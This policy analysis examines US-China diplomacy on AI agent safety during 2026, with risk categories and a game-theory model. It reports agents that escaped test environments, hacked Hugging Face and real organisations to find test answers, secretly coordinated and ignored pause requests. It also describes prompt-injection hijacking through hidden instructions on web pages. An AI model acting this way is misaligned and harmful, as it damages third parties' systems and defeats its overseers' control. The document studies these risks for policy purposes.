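# US-China Cooperation on the Safety of AI Agents: The Obstacles and the Possible Rules

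## AI agents in the United States and China, and the talks so far

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable agents. People use them to write software, run errands online and do office work. The same abilities let an agent break into a computer or wipe the wrong database in either country. In 2026 the two governments began official talks on these risks. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

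Cooperation of this kind could range from a telephone call when an agent escapes its operators' control to common rules with inspectors who check compliance. The September announcements are much closer to the first of these.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model on its own only produces text. A chatbot shows that text to a person and waits for a reply. In an agent, ordinary software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, treats some of the text as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model.

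For example, someone might ask an agent to book a train to a wedding in Lyon, arriving before six on Friday, for less than €100. The harness sends the model this request and a list of the available tools (a browser, the person's calendar and a saved payment card). The model outputs a short line of structured text that means "open the railway's site and search Friday's trains". The harness opens the site, adds the resulting page below the original request, and sends everything to the model again. The model then outputs a command to check the calendar. The calendar shows a meeting until noon, which rules out the two cheapest trains, and the harness adds this to the text. Over the next few steps, the agent searches for later trains, selects a seat for €84, fills in a form and enters the card number. If the site returns an error, the harness adds the error message too, and the model's next output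 is usually an attempt to work around it. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the person instead of a command, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

The accumulated material is the agent's working memory, which has a maximum size. On long jobs, the harness has the model write notes to a file and load them later, or replaces older material with a summary, so the agent can work on one task for hours or days. But if the summary omits an instruction, such as "ask me before paying", that instruction no longer has any effect.

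A developer can program the harness to stop and ask at risky moments. But each stop takes time, and people use agents to avoid having to watch them, so they have a reason to turn the stops off. Text from strangers creates a separate problem, because the model reads the railway's web page along with the person's request and has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. An attacker can hide a line on the page telling any visiting agent to send the card details to another address. This attack, which security researchers call agent hijacking, sometimes works.

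### Why an agent is a different problem from a chatbot

When a chatbot gives harmful advice, such as how to break into a server, a person still has to carry it out. That person works slowly and answers to the police of the country they live in. An AI agent can carry out the break-in itself, and it can finish several hundred such actions before anyone has read the first complaint.

The loop works the same way wherever the website is. The user may be in Jakarta, the model in a data centre in Virginia and the damaged server in Hangzhou. All three governments then have a claim to be told what happened, but it isn't settled which of them should inform the others. Copying makes this worse. A model is a file, so a company with enough chips can start ten thousand copies as easily as one, and so can someone who steals or downloads the file. Every copy has the same flaws.

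In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the leading American in the talks with China, discussed a runaway hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI tools. He blamed the management of OpenAI rather than "a group of agents", according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Chinese-language report from Hong Kong. He said AI laboratories must answer for what they do and can slow their research whenever they like. Both companies have large American operations, so an American minister could assign the blame without involving another government. If the victim had been in Shenzhen, the incident would have become a matter between two governments, and China would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

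### Who builds them

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three keep their leading models closed, which means customers can use a model over the internet but cannot download it. Because the model runs only on computers the company controls, the company can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model.

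Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, mostly publish their models' weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The maker cannot see who is using it and cannot recall it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones. (The pattern has exceptions on both sides. OpenAI and Google have released smaller open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest ones closed.)

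Because of this split, the two governments have different worries. If the gap stays at several months, an ability that an American laboratory keeps behind its own safeguards this spring may be available by winter in a model that anyone can download for free and no company can switch off. An understanding that relied on developers to police their customers would cover most American agents but miss most Chinese ones.

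Beijing has the opposite complaint, that China can't get access to the closed models. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the presidents' meeting in May 2026, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributed the change of mood to Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities that the company released only to a limited group. Chinese officials at first treated the model as American hype, or as a pretext for shutting China out. Later, according to Lee, they came to fear that US firms would build powerful cyber tools and deny them to Chinese users, leaving Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. That would give Beijing a selfish reason to want a protocol on misuse and crisis communication, and such reasons tend to last longer than goodwill. But Lee also thought that Beijing sees agents as a chance to leap ahead, and so will probably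 write guardrails and speed up deployment at the same time. This is one analyst's reading of a government that rarely explains its thinking, but it fits what Chinese officials have since agreed to.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

Government-to-government talks on AI, which diplomats call Track 1 talks, began in Geneva in May 2024, when White House and State Department officials under President Biden met officials from China's foreign ministry. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the new dialogue began, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it survived the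 change of US administration. The governments held no formal talks on the risks of AI for about two years after Geneva.

Unofficial talks continued. Track 2 talks bring together academics, company staff and former officials, who can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. One Track 1.5 series began in 2023 and continued after the Geneva channel ended. Its third session took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Chinese government agencies and think tanks met guests that included the Asia Society, and the agenda covered AI, political trust and trade.

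The effect of such meetings is hard to measure. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discussed the role of Track 2 alongside the official dialogue in a podcast episode, and suggested that keeping channels open may itself lower the risk. That seems right, within limits. Experts who have met for years can hand their governments a draft or explain what the other side means by a word, but they cannot make a ministry answer the telephone.

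Track 1 returned with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, in answer to a question at a daily briefing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), in the version on the Chinese government's website, gives no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue. The dialogue had still not started two months later, when Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relaying Reuters, described the planned September meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

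### New York and Washington, September 2026

That meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and in one sentence at the end, after the paragraphs on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, speaking four days after the meeting, called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier, outside that mechanism. The subject has now resumed as one item in the eighth round of a tariff negotiation, under officials who mainly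 handle trade and finance.

Bessent gave more detail. In a CNBC interview summarised by 信報財經新聞, he said that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He hoped to start on protocols so that both governments would share a view of the main risks. Among these he named runaway agents and non-state actors (criminals, terrorists or others who act for no government), including those who operate in cyberspace. The American side therefore named agents as a risk from the beginning. It is harder to tell whether the Chinese side did the same, because its statements that week referred only to AI in general.

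Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. It produced the two commitments that everything since has referred to: a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two sides did not settle what would count as an incident or what they would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole, though analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

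The two governments published separate texts, which differ on when the next exchange would occur. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said "by November 2026", while the text China's State Council issued a day later said "in November 2026"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both. An October meeting would have satisfied the first wording but not the second. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November as the date of the next round. The difference is probably just loose drafting, but it lets both governments claim later that they kept their word.

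### The name "super intelligence"

The other difference is that the American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to them as an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) placed the renaming at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, while ChinaTechNews.com connected it with his social media posts. The whole administration has since adopted the term. The website carrying The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a notice of an interview Trump gave from Shenzhen, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its priorities.

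AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, to mean an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything. No such AI exists yet, and the hotline in the September texts is not limited to one. The American text's "SI incident" is the Chinese text's "AI incident", and a present-day agent that breaks into a hospital's computers could qualify under either. Some news reports confuse the two meanings by printing "superintelligence" where Trump said "SI", so it is worth checking which one a headline means.

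Even the name is in minor dispute. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the State Council then published its own text without it. The dispute matters in practice only because it shows that the governments could not publish matching wording on a point one of them had just announced as agreed. A joint definition of "serious incident" will probably take longer.

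### Shenzhen, and whether the November round took place

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. In his prepared remarks, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries.

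Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and divided the time between AI, Iran, farm exports and trade. In the background, Ng (2026) described new friction over American limits on advanced AI chips in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The account on the Chinese government's website, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the technology's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

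The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but it remains unconfirmed whether their officials also held the promised separate round of the AI dialogue, there or elsewhere. Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, name any officials who might have attended one, or give a date for another.

The silence is only weak evidence that the round fell through. The New York session got one sentence at the end of a trade report, and the commerce ministry took four days to describe it as a first dialogue. A November session could have taken place just as quietly within another economic meeting. Both governments may also count the presidents' conversation as the "exchange" they had promised, which the September wording would allow. The difference matters a lot for judging the dialogue. Presidents can produce a sentence about human control in an hour that also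 covers many other subjects, but officials and technical staff would need days of meetings to work out who calls whom when an agent escapes.

The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The current trade truce runs out less than a month later, on 10 January 2027.

### The positions of Trump and Xi

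Trump opposes new rules for AI, especially global ones. On the morning of Xi's visit to the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Associated Press, carried by Naharnet as *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). He was claiming that existing law and the prosecutors at the US Department of Justice (DOJ) are enough. He said he resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

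His summary of the Chinese position was contradicted the same day. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the same summit where Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes a similar split in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again asked for human control.

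Trump left a small opening for guardrails on AI. In an interview with NBC on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This comes from *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) by BigGo Finance, an aggregator. The headline reports an agreement, but Trump's remarks sound more like a description of a general shared view. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation designed to control and suppress SI.

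Xi's formula is easier to agree with, partly because it is so general. "Under human control" doesn't specify which humans, which systems, or what happens to a developer who loses control of an agent. Bessent, whose administration rejects global rules, has said much the same thing, speaking of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Each position also suits the country that holds it. Limits on the most advanced models would bind American companies first, because they are ahead. China, some months behind, gives up less by asking for coordination and gains standing with the many countries that want it. Lee's account of the alarm over Mythos suggests that at least part of Xi's concern is real, but his speech about human control does not amount to an offer to restrain any Chinese developer.

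The two governments therefore disagree mainly about means. Both say that people should stay in charge of AI, but one refuses to write international regulations requiring it. A warning channel and an exchange of testing methods avoid this disagreement because neither requires a president to accept a limit on what his country's companies may build, which is probably why Bessent listed them first.

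## Deciding which dangers from agents both governments want to prevent

In September the two governments promised to talk about the risks of AI without saying which ones. Bessent has named runaway agents and non-state actors, while Chinese officials have mostly spoken of AI in general. The governments therefore first need to agree on a short list of dangers. It needs to be short because each danger will require its own definitions, contacts and experts, and if one side suspects that an entry is a trick, that could spoil the talks on the others.

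A danger belongs on the list if it meets three conditions. The first is that the harm crosses borders. American regulators can respond on their own if an agent at a bank in Ohio deletes the bank's records, but they would probably need Beijing's help if it deleted the records of a supplier in Suzhou.

To count as a danger both governments want to prevent, a harm should benefit neither of them. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities, does not meet this criterion. American laboratories regard it as theft, but a Chinese developer that did it would end up with a better model.

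Officials must also be able to discuss the danger without giving the other government a new capability. This has been possible even with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that block an unauthorised detonation. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the warheads.

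Few dangers fully meet all three conditions, but negotiators can often exclude the part that doesn't. For example, two governments that would never exchange information about testing models for bioweapons knowledge could still tell each other about a gang that had tried to buy the ingredients.

### What rivals can safely discuss

The story of the nuclear locks comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, who studied what cooperation on AI safety might give away. They looked at four areas of technical work:

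- protocols, meaning written procedures and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident
- verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it
- evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves
- infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software for safety research

For each area, they judged how likely joint work was to advance dangerous AI worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

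| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

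Protocols are the safest because the parties mostly write down what both already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do, and the same techniques help anyone who wants a more capable model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge also need specialists, whose knowledge is sensitive.

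Bucknall and colleagues concluded that protocols and verification are the easier areas, but they didn't advise against attempting the other two. The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and a Chinese group might have been more worried about inspectors in data centres. The ratings also don't account for how much good the cooperation would do.

Their ratings apply to kinds of work, so they don't settle whether a given danger is safe to discuss, which depends on how much detail the two sides share. An official can tell a rival that an agent escaped from a test and spent a week inside another company's systems, and can describe who noticed and how they shut it down. That is close to sharing a protocol. Handing over the full log, with every step of the break-in, would be closer to sharing an evaluation, and the log could serve as a manual for repeating it.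 Bessent hopes the two sides will exchange good practice on testing models before release. Such an exchange falls between these, and his officials will have to decide early how much detail to share.

### What each country already worries about

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared what each country tells its own public and companies. They left out international declarations, which are easy to sign and on which governments tend to agree. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models.

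Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and tagged 241 Chinese and 189 American passages with the risk or policy each concerned. Two of them then separately graded the overlap on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that the two countries' understanding partly overlapped, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views.

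| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works or decides; systems that don't perform reliably |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Loss of privacy |

The "dangerous capabilities" entry matters most for agents, and the two countries only partly agree on it. Documents from both mention chemical and biological weapons and AI-written malware, but a Chinese standards committee included AI-assisted weapons in a 2024 draft and removed them from a later one. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, includes hazardous chemicals among the more than 20 items on which it tests models, but classifies them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. The test in the American documents is whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than it would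 be with an internet search. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more in the American documents.

This evidence is old, and some of the American material no longer reflects policy. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which featured heavily, is no longer in force. All 44 documents also predate the agents that caused trouble in 2026. The comparison is a decent guide to lasting habits of thought, such as the Chinese tendency to treat AI safety as a matter of controlling content, but not to either government's present position.

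The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is a newer sign of Chinese priorities. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with a colleague from Cambridge, and contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and CAICT, among many others. They do not speak for any government. The report ranks crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks. It puts loss of control over highly autonomous systems in a separate, catastrophic category, describes the triggers as poorly understood, and recommends studying this risk ahead of time.

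Bessent's list and the Chinese-led list therefore both include criminals. Runaway agents are near the top of Bessent's list and further down the Chinese-led one, although Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control plainly covers them.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent exceeds its authority when it does something its user or developer never allowed, without an outsider pushing it to. Most of the evidence of this came from artificial tests until 2026, when two American companies disclosed that it had happened on real systems.

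OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI tools, and parts of OpenAI's own research systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An ordinary program would have stopped or crashed, but these agents kept trying, and some took more risks the longer they worked on a task.

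Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own models until 20 July, four days later and about ten days after the break-in began, even though both are American companies with good reason to cooperate.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in all. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

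Anthropic at first blamed this mainly on the configuration mistake. In August it found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed, and a much larger search then found no others as serious. In September Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, having found that the models had interpreted plain signs of a real target in whatever way let them continue. When the company recreated part of the worst case in a simulation, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

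The six failures in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, occurred in hacking tests, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to an agent booking trains. But milder cases have also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access to it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added lesser incidents, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but the White House responded with a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on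 US government websites* (2026).

Such incidents can easily cross a border, since an agent searching online for an answer isn't confined to one country. Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into, so outsiders can't tell whether any were abroad. The Hugging Face case involved China in an odd way, because the company ran a Chinese AI model on its own machines to help deal with the attack, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported.

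Neither government seems to have anything to gain from a runaway agent. They can also discuss the danger fairly safely, because the companies have already published accounts of it that anyone in Beijing can read.

Awkwardly, the companies that have reported incidents are American, and on one narrow measure the Chinese models look better behaved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, checked logs of 40 hacking exercises to see which models had passed by finding the answer online. It found three instances for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for two DeepSeek models and one Alibaba model, according to NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs. The number of attempts differed between models, and a weaker agent may be worse at finding the answers, so these results are weak evidence about Chinese agents in general.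 OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match its own soon. Chinese developers may then have incidents to report too, and the talks would be easier if the two governments had already agreed that reporting an incident isn't an admission of guilt.

### Agents hijacked by outsiders

NIST warns that attackers can hijack an agent by planting text in a page it reads, and can then make it steal its user's data or run malicious code. The attacker, the victim, the agent's maker and the server hosting the page can be in four different countries.

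The best-known comparison of American and Chinese agents comes from CAISI, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Three of the American models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). To test for hijacking, CAISI gave agents ordinary jobs in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions for them to encounter. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the American models.

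American officials will want to quote that number in the talks, but it has limits. A ratio of 12 could mean 5% against 60% or 0.5% against 6%, which would call for very different responses. The comparison covers one Chinese company, and models that are now more than a year old. The result also depends on which attacks the testers tried, since an American model trained against familiar attacks would do well on a test made up of them. CAISI's earlier experiments showed that a system that resists known attacks may fall to a new one, and that testing repeated attempts gives a more realistic picture than testing a single attempt (NIST lists both among its lessons).

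A Chinese official would also point out that CAISI ran the test. Its evaluation reported the findings on hijacking alongside a complaint that DeepSeek models repeat Communist Party narratives, and also served Washington's aim of winning customers for American AI. This does not make the result wrong, and nothing in the published findings suggests that the large gap was an artefact. But Beijing is unlikely to accept the result as a neutral starting point.

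CAISI has since tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4, on capability and cost. DeepSeek reported that V4 was competitive with the best American models. CAISI found it weaker on several tests missing from DeepSeek's report, including one of hacking skill, but cheaper than other models of similar ability. NIST noted that CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. When each country's tests favor its own models, as these do, the two sides could usefully agree first on how to run a hijacking test and deal with the scores later.

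Chinese authorities were already warning the public about hijacked agents, and about agents that overstep their instructions, months before the talks in New York. The warnings concerned OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent written by an Austrian developer, which people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned that badly configured copies exposed users to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March the national computer emergency centre published a list of OpenClaw's risks, including hidden instructions on web pages and agents that delete important data after misreading a request.

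Both governments want their own citizens' agents to be hard to hijack. It is less clear that they want the same for each other's agents, because an intelligence service benefits if it can plant instructions in text that a rival ministry's agents read, and state-backed hackers already use AI agents. American companies also gain customers when Chinese agents look unsafe. These incentives rule out a broad promise to fight hijacking together. The two governments could still agree to something narrower, such as warning each other when criminals are using a new kind of hijacking attack against the public.

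### Agents used by criminals and terrorists

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security centre have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Members from both sides have published essays on whether their countries could work together against misuse of AI by non-state actors. The first essay, Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, lists what such groups could do with AI, from tailored phishing emails to cheap drones that pick their own targets. His example for agents is a criminal group running hundreds or thousands of them at once against a bank or a power company. He worries most about biological weapons, where a model could guide an amateur through steps that used to need an expert.

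Most of the essays discuss harms that could happen, but criminals have already begun using agents. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for it.

Chan argues for common limits on what models will help with, because if only one country's developers refuse a request, a criminal will take it to the other country's models. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts and their possible identities. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese authors, sees an advantage in this subject because neither country would have to restrain its own AI. They would only have to keep third parties from the worst uses. That is probably why nearly everyone includes non-state actors among the dangers both governments want to prevent.

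The other essays are less sure how far this goes. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that nuclear weapons inspectors could look for, and he doubts that such measures will succeed while the major powers are using the same technologies against each other. Qi Haotian, another Chinese author, supports cooperation on specific uses, such as intrusions into hospitals or help with designing pathogens, but only if it doesn't become a general restriction on the spread of AI to poorer countries. That condition is a real constraint, because the surest way to keep a capable model from terrorists is not to publish its weights, and that would hurt Chinese developers far more than American ones. Zheng adds that an agreement between two countries would leave criminals free to use the least regulated systems elsewhere.

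The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist, a problem that the essays mostly don't discuss. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, but China still regards it as a serious threat. An American company that passed on the names of suspicious users could help China find dissidents. Governments also sometimes shelter or hire criminal hackers. It would be safer to define the danger by the act, such as an attack on a hospital or an attempt to make a pathogen, rather than by lists of groups. The governments could then share warnings about methods and targets, and handle each request for a name separately.

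### Accidents among interacting agents

Agents that each work properly can still do damage together. A retailer's buying agent in Chicago and a factory's sales agent in Shenzhen might negotiate overnight and commit both firms to an order that neither wanted. Much simpler trading programs did something similar on 6 May 2010, when their reactions to one another helped drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour.

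For modern agents, the best evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages. They divided up the work, shared discoveries, and sometimes dropped their own tasks to work on the group's. Before the break-in, they had already generated so much activity that they knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. They also interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause. According to OpenAI, one agent stopped to question whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

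That was a single episode at one company, among copies of closely related models. Anthropic looked for coordination in its own four incidents and found none, since each run involved only one agent. No publicly known accident has yet involved agents from both an American company and a Chinese one.

Accidents between American and Chinese companies' agents are unusually easy for the two governments to discuss because there is a lack of cases. Neither government has an advantage to protect, and neither would gain from such an accident. But officials can't write a sensible rule against an accident that nobody has described in any detail. They could now ask researchers in both countries to let American and Chinese agents trade or negotiate with each other in a closed test, using models that anyone can already download.

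### The four dangers compared

The danger of agents exceeding their authority is the best candidate for cooperation and has the strongest evidence behind it. Misuse by non-state actors has the widest political support but needs a careful definition. Only part of the hijacking problem is suitable for joint work, and accidents among agents are for now a subject for research.

| Danger | Does the harm cross borders? | Does neither government gain? | Can they discuss it without handing over capability? | Result |
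|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that exceed their authority | Yes, an agent can reach a victim in any country | Yes | Yes, if they describe what happened and how it ended, and leave out the method | Survives |
| Agents hijacked by outsiders | Yes | Only in part: both want to protect their own users, but spies can hijack agents too | Defences and test methods, yes; new attacks, only with care | Survives for criminal attacks on the public |
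| Agents used by non-state actors | Yes | Mostly, unless a government shelters or hires the group | Warnings about methods and targets, yes; weapons tests, no | Survives if they define it by the act |
| Accidents among interacting agents | Probably, though no cross-border case is publicly known | Yes | Yes, using models that are already public | Joint research first, rules later |

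## Choosing a form of cooperation when neither side trusts the other

Even if the two governments agree that agents exceeding their authority endanger them both, they may do little about it, because precautions take time and neither government knows whether the other is taking them. An American laboratory that spends three months checking whether a new agent can escape falls three months behind a Chinese competitor that skips the check, and the competitor's agent can still break into American computers.

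### When restraint pays

A simple game shows why fear of an accident may not be enough. Each government either restrains its developers, by making them show before a new agent goes online that they can contain it, or lets them rush. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a government, counting both its safety and its position against its rival.

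| | China restrains | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **United States rushes** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Both governments do best when both show restraint. But Washington gets nothing if it shows restraint and Beijing rushes, so its best choice depends on how likely it thinks Beijing is to show restraint. If that probability is p, restraint is worth 4p to Washington on average, because it gets 4 if Beijing also shows restraint and 0 if Beijing rushes. Rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, because Washington gets 3 if Beijing shows restraint and 2 if Beijing also rushes. Restraint is the better choice when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds.

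A government that puts the chance of its rival showing restraint at 60% will therefore rush, although both want the same outcome. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag but are tempted to leave and chase a hare. Information helps because if each government's estimate rises from 60% to 70%, both will show restraint.

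If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, it exceeds the payoff for joint restraint. Rushing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint, at 4p, is worth more only if p is above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Rushing is therefore the better choice whatever the other government does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not help, because even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by rushing. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty for rushing.

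Which game the governments are in depends on what a country actually gains by being the only one to rush. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the case with the highest stakes, a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The two philosophers doubt that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else, as people who want their country to race usually assume. Domination might require a very long lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model, copy it through distillation or sabotage the data centre.

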